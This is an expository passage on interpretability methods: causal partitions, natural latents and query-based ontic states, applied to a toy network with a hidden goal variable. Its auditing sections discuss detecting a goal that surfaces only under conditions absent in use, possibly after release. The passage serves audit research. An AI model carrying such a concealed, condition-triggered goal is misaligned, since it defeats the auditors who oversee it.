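Levels of description can be compared by the share of the information in a state that helps to predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the internal energy contains 33.3 bits of information, of which 28.9 bits, or 87%, help to predict the energy a millisecond later. For the complete molecular description, the share is only about 50%, even over a nanosecond. This is a good reason to describe the gas by its energy. The measure doesn't favour four classes over eight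 in the toy network, though, because the network's state never changes, so all the information in it is useful for prediction at either level.

### Observing and intervening

A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates this with images that contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes a certain behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and puts a vertical bar in the image. An analyst who only observes can use both kinds of bar to predict the behaviour, and so divides the images into four classes. If the analyst can alter the images, they find that adding a vertical bar does not affect the behaviour, which leaves two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

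Chalupka and colleagues call these the *observational partition* and the *causal partition*. Their Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. At first this seems to contradict the result that adding interventions can only split classes, since the partition found by intervening has fewer classes.

The observer measures how often the behaviour follows an image that happened to appear, while the experimenter measures how often it follows an image that the experimenter put there. These are different readouts, and neither person's list of tests contains the other's, so there is no contradiction. An analyst who kept both lists would get a partition that refines the partition each list gives.

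The eight-state network can show the same effect if *m* is related to *n*. Suppose half of all prompts have *n* = 1, and *m* is 0 for 30% of those prompts and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. Suppose also that *t* and *g* are unrelated to *m*. In the last column, the analyst overwrites the state and leaves *m* to vary as it does across all prompts.

| State (*t*, *g*, *n*) | Chance of output 1 when the state occurs | Chance of output 1 when the analyst sets the state |
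|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who only observes finds six classes, because *n* carries information about *m*. An analyst who sets the state breaks that connection and finds the four classes for *t* and *g*. So an intervention can remove a misleading distinction, but it can also create one, as copying *n* over *g* can.

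The idea behind the theorem is that two states with different effects look the same to an observer only if the hidden factor exactly cancels the difference, which is rare among all possible systems. Chalupka and colleagues use this to reduce the number of experiments. If every state in an observational class has the same effect, the analyst needs only one experiment per class.

But the theorem as worded concerns systems that share a given observational partition, and the argument fails for those systems. Once two states match under observation, the unlikely match has already happened and may well be a coincidence. Suppose *m* is 0 for 30% of the prompts with *n* = 1 and never for the others. An observer always sees (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) produce 1, but when an analyst sets these states, they produce 1 with probabilities of 1 and 0.85. The same happens with any percentage above zero. The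 coincidence argument supports a different claim, that observation will rarely merge two states already known to have different effects. An analyst looking for a hidden goal should therefore test several members of each observational class.

In these experiments, the researcher chooses the behaviour in advance. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, remove that choice by grouping causes and effects at the same time. They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar produced a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produced a rhythm with the same probability. Some neurons sometimes followed another rhythm unrelated to the images. The method found the four classes of image and the four classes of response, and ignored the unrelated rhythm.

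They prove that this partition is the coarsest that keeps all the information about how changing the input changes the response. Some systems also have coarser levels that keep part of it. In the simulation, grouping the images by whether they contain a horizontal bar is enough to predict the pulse. Grouping them by vertical bars is not enough, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. Almost all possible systems have no such coarser level, so finding one suggests that the system contains separate mechanisms.

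The eight-state network has many coarser levels because its outputs are deterministic. If the analyst records two outputs for each state, one with *m* = 1 and one with *m* = 0, each of the four classes for *t* and *g* always gives its own pair of outputs. Any coarser grouping of the classes therefore predicts a matching grouping of the pairs. There are 13 such groupings, not counting the one that puts all four classes together. Grouping by *t* predicts the first output, and grouping by *g* predicts whether the two outputs differ, so the hidden goal appears as a level even if nobody looked for it. But grouping by *t* XOR *g* predicts the second output, and separating the class with *t* = 0 and *g* = 0 from the rest predicts whether both outputs are 0. All 13 groupings meet the conditions, and the analyst picks out *g* because they are interested in goals.

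Chalupka and colleagues say that whether useful large-scale classes exist is an empirical question. They acknowledge that the classes may be barely coarser than the raw measurements. For a language model, that would mean millions of classes with only a few states in each. Such a description would be accurate but would not help a reader.

### Concepts that translate between observers

Two observers might use different concepts and still be able to translate between them. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, gives conditions under which translation must be possible. The observers agree about the probabilities of two sets of measurements, but each explains them with a different hidden variable. The two sets must be independent once the value of either variable is known.

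The first observer's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that either set of measurements is enough to determine it. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent. If someone rolls the die 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls and the last 500 are independent given the bias, and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

If the first observer's variable is natural, the other's must determine it. The other observer's variable must contain any information that both batches reveal, or the batches wouldn't be independent given that variable. The reverse also holds. The other observer might use either batch itself as a variable, so translation is guaranteed only if the first observer's variable can be recovered from either batch alone.

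Suppose each batch contains two runs of the eight-state network on the same state, one with *m* = 1 and one with *m* = 0. Each batch alone reveals *t* and *g*, which together determine every output, so (*t*, *g*) is a natural latent. An observer whose concept also includes *n* can translate it into *t* and *g* by ignoring *n*. If each batch also includes a run in which the analyst copies *n* over *g*, the natural latent becomes (*t*, *g*, *n*). Natural latents therefore support a division into four classes only if both observers study the unaltered network.

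*Natural Latents* also suggests why different minds might often arrive at the same concepts. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the measurements, so a system with limited capacity has reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that each set of measurements determines, so it suits a system that can't rely on any one input.

Critics reply with a simpler explanation for the similarities between current AI systems, which is that these systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made, mostly about things of a size that people can see and handle. Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but people also designed the instruments and decided where to point them. Networks trained on data about things at another scale might learn other concepts.

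This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only observers who already agree on what to measure and what to expect. But it does give us less reason to expect such agreement to be common. Natural latents also don't always exist. The guarantee allows for small errors in the two conditions, but small disagreements between the observers' predictions can sometimes undermine it. It would be useful to train networks on data from different scales and instruments and test which concepts they still share.

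### Asking every admissible question

Another way to avoid dependence on one analyst's tools is to define a state by the answers to every question that anyone could properly ask, as *Ontic state recovery through prediction* does. The full set of these questions is the *query universe*, and the complete list of answers is an *ontic state* ("ontic" means concerning how things are, as opposed to what someone knows about them). An analyst's signature covers only the questions in the analyst's repertoire, so classes based on signatures may merge different ontic states.

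The preprint uses *query ambiguity* to measure how much a limited set of questions leaves open. This is the largest difference there can be between two states' answers to any admissible question when the states agree on the questions asked so far. Suppose the only admissible questions about the eight-state network are what it outputs when left alone and what it outputs when *m* is set to 0. After only the first question, the ambiguity is 1, because two states with the same answer to it may have opposite answers to the second. After both questions, the ambiguity is 0, and the four classes are the ontic states.

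If the universe also includes copying *n* over *g* with *m* set to 0, there are eight ontic states, and the ambiguity after the first two questions is still 1. The definition doesn't determine whether there are four ontic states or eight until someone has fixed the universe.

The preprint takes the universe as given and describes its notion of state as "model-relative". In its neural recordings, a query specifies a neuron and a length of time over which to measure its activity. The equipment puts a practical limit on such a list, but an analyst who can edit a network has no comparable limit:

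- If every conceivable edit is admissible, every state is in a class of its own.
- If only conditions that arise in use are admissible, the toy network has four classes, or two if *m* never becomes 0. These are the classes that its own behaviour picks out.
- If the analyst's interests determine what is admissible, the classes are relative to the analyst, as Joshi and colleagues say.

The proposal doesn't settle whether the classes belong to the model. It is more useful as a measure of what a limited investigation may have missed. One of its theorems shows that any attempt to reconstruct a full list of answers from a limited set has a worst-case error of at least half the ambiguity. In the toy network, for example, someone who knows only the ordinary output can do no better than guess 0.5 for the output when *m* is 0.

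The experiments also leave the question of admissibility open. In the synthetic systems, the researchers wrote the rules for every response, so they could check the complete list of answers. Nobody has such rules for the rat brains in the recordings, so the researchers used the internal values of a trained reference model as a stand-in for the brain's state and tested how well a smaller model could recover them. Training the smaller model improved the score by about 0.024 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a small gain in recovering one model's internal values from another, and it provides little evidence about the state of a brain.

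### Evidence that would bear on the disagreement

Everyone in this debate can accept that a fixed repertoire of interventions and a fixed readout give a definite partition. They disagree about whether anything except the analyst's purposes makes one repertoire better than another. Joshi and colleagues can treat the split between values of *n* as real, as long as the analyst names the edit that produced it. Anyone who takes the level from the network's own behaviour would reject the split because it is a fact about a modified network.

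They also disagree about distinctions that appear only under a condition that never arises in use, as *g* does if *m* is always 1. An auditor has good reason to count *g*, because a condition that has never occurred may occur after the model's release.

If analysts with independent sets of interventions found the same classes, that would be useful evidence that the classes belong to the model. One team might only add text to prompts, another might edit activations, and a third might remove components. The teams would have little reason to agree if the classes mainly reflected their tools. Agreement between added text and internal edits would be especially informative, because added text can only produce states that the model can reach in use.

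However, the repertoires have to be fully independent. There are 105 ways to divide eight states into four pairs, so two such partitions chosen at random would match with a probability of 1 in 105. But if both teams also observe the unaltered network, both will separate the states by *t*. Only nine partitions into pairs are then possible, and the chance of a match rises to 1 in 9. The teams' agreement about *t* provides no extra evidence, since they found it with the same test.

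The measure of agreement matters too. The partition by *t* and *g* and the partition by *t* and *n* agree on whether two states belong together for 20 of the 28 pairs of states, or 71%. This figure overstates the agreement, because both partitions separate all 20 of those pairs and there is no pair that both merge. A better measure would count the pairs that both partitions merge and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

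Teams can also agree because they fitted their methods to the same expected answer. If each team trains a flexible alignment map to find the same algorithm, their success shows little, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to a network that solves the task. The teams should settle their interventions and rules for grouping states before they compare results.

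Agreement that two states differ is stronger evidence than agreement that they are the same. If a new set of interventions splits classes that several teams had agreed on, the earlier agreement reflected a limitation they shared. If independent sets of interventions keep producing incompatible classifications as they grow, that would support the view that the classes depend mainly on the analyst's tools.
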